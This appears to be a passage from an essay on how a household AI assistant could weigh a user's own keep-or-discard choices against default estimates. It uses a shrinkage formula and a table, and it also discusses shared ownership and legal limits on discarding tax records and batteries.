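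*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) extends this argument by applying thick models of value to institutions as well as AI systems. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that common training methods fix the model's target when developers collect the data, so the model keeps following old judgments while the user and the world change. A default set of folders also becomes outdated unless someone revises it.

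### How much weight to give each

An assistant doesn't have to choose once and for all between a default and Ruth's own categories. It can start with the default and rely on it less as it learns about her. If Ruth has given n relevant examples, the assistant can predict

P(keep) = n/(n + k) × (estimate from Ruth's examples) + k/(n + k) × (default estimate)

where k is the number of examples at which the two count equally. The default estimate can come from a fixed scheme or from a language model. With k = 20, five examples give Ruth's own evidence a weight of .2, and sixty give it .75.

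| Examples from the user | k = 2 | k = 20 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .33 | .05 | .005 |
| 5 | .71 | .20 | .02 |
| 20 | .91 | .50 | .09 |
| 60 | .97 | .75 | .23 |

Suppose people keep 10% of their chipped mugs, but Ruth has kept all five of the family things she has come across. With k = 20, the probability that she wants her grandparent's mug is .28. With k = 2, it is .74. Under the costs from "Acting while the boundary is uncertain", the assistant should ask her in both cases, so setting k too high would mean she has to answer some extra questions. A program that always acted on the more likely answer would throw the mug away when k was 20.

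In the simplest statistical model, the right k is the variation within one person's choices divided by the variation between people. The earlier formula for ticket stubs is a special case, with a + b in place of k. That sum was 20 when people's habits were alike and 0.5 when they were sharply divided.

A k of 20 is therefore probably much too high for keepsakes. In the repeated survey that Ahn and colleagues analysed, 61% of the variation in how people deviated from the average answer was lasting. If the other 39% was noise, k for a repeated question is .39/.61, or about 0.64, so a person's single earlier answer should get a weight of about .61. The mug is a new question, and Ruth's choices about other things are weaker evidence than an earlier answer about the mug would be, so k should be higher than 0.64. A k of 20 would suit categories that people mostly agree on, such as screenshots.

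Near-duplicate examples and hurried approvals should add little to n. If Ruth says "keep anything with handwriting on it", she has given a rule, and the assistant should follow it instead of adding 1 to n. It should keep separate counts for packing and for taxes. It shouldn't raise k because a mistake would be serious. The rule for deciding whether to keep, ask or discard should account for that, and counting it twice would make the assistant slow to learn where Ruth most needs it to.

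A better default would also improve the starting point. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes a method that groups similar users and learns from each group's combined feedback, which helps when individuals give few or inconsistent answers. This would help Owen if the assistant could recognise him as someone who keeps what he can use or claim. Otherwise the formula, like the pooled packing records, will work badly for him while n is small.

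### What one user can't decide

Some things in Ruth's flat aren't hers. *HippoCamp* notes that personal files also involve family members and colleagues, and the photographs that Davidov nearly lost were his wife's. If Ruth and Owen shared a cupboard, averaging their wishes would give both the mug and the cable about a 50% chance of staying, though each matters a great deal to one of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss giving copyright holders a veto over uses of their work that most people would enjoy. If Ruth and Owen could each veto discarding anything in the cupboard, the mug and the cable would both stay, but only the bill and the battery would be thrown away. It would be better to find out who owns each thing and give that person the veto. The child's drawing is a harder case, because the child may want it one day and can't yet say so.

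The law limits what Ruth can do even with things that are plainly hers. She throws away the paid electricity bill on moving day, but if she is self-employed in the United Kingdom, she must keep her tax records for at least five years after the 31 January deadline for the return. The assistant could therefore be wrong to throw the bill away even if it correctly judges that the bill isn't a keepsake. It should tell her about the rule and offer to scan the bill so she can throw away the paper.

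The dead battery in the box is harder to sort than it seemed, because a damaged or crushed battery can start a fire in a waste lorry, and European Union law requires people to discard batteries separately from mixed household waste. A very high k wouldn't enforce this, because even with k = 200, a thousand batteries dropped in the kitchen bin would give the user's habit a weight of .83. The assistant should treat such rules as fixed limits on what it may do, as Kazeev and Phan do with lawfulness, and learn Ruth's preferences only within them. Waste rules vary from place to place, so the assistant needs to check the local ones. Until it has, it can leave the battery in a tray away from the bin.
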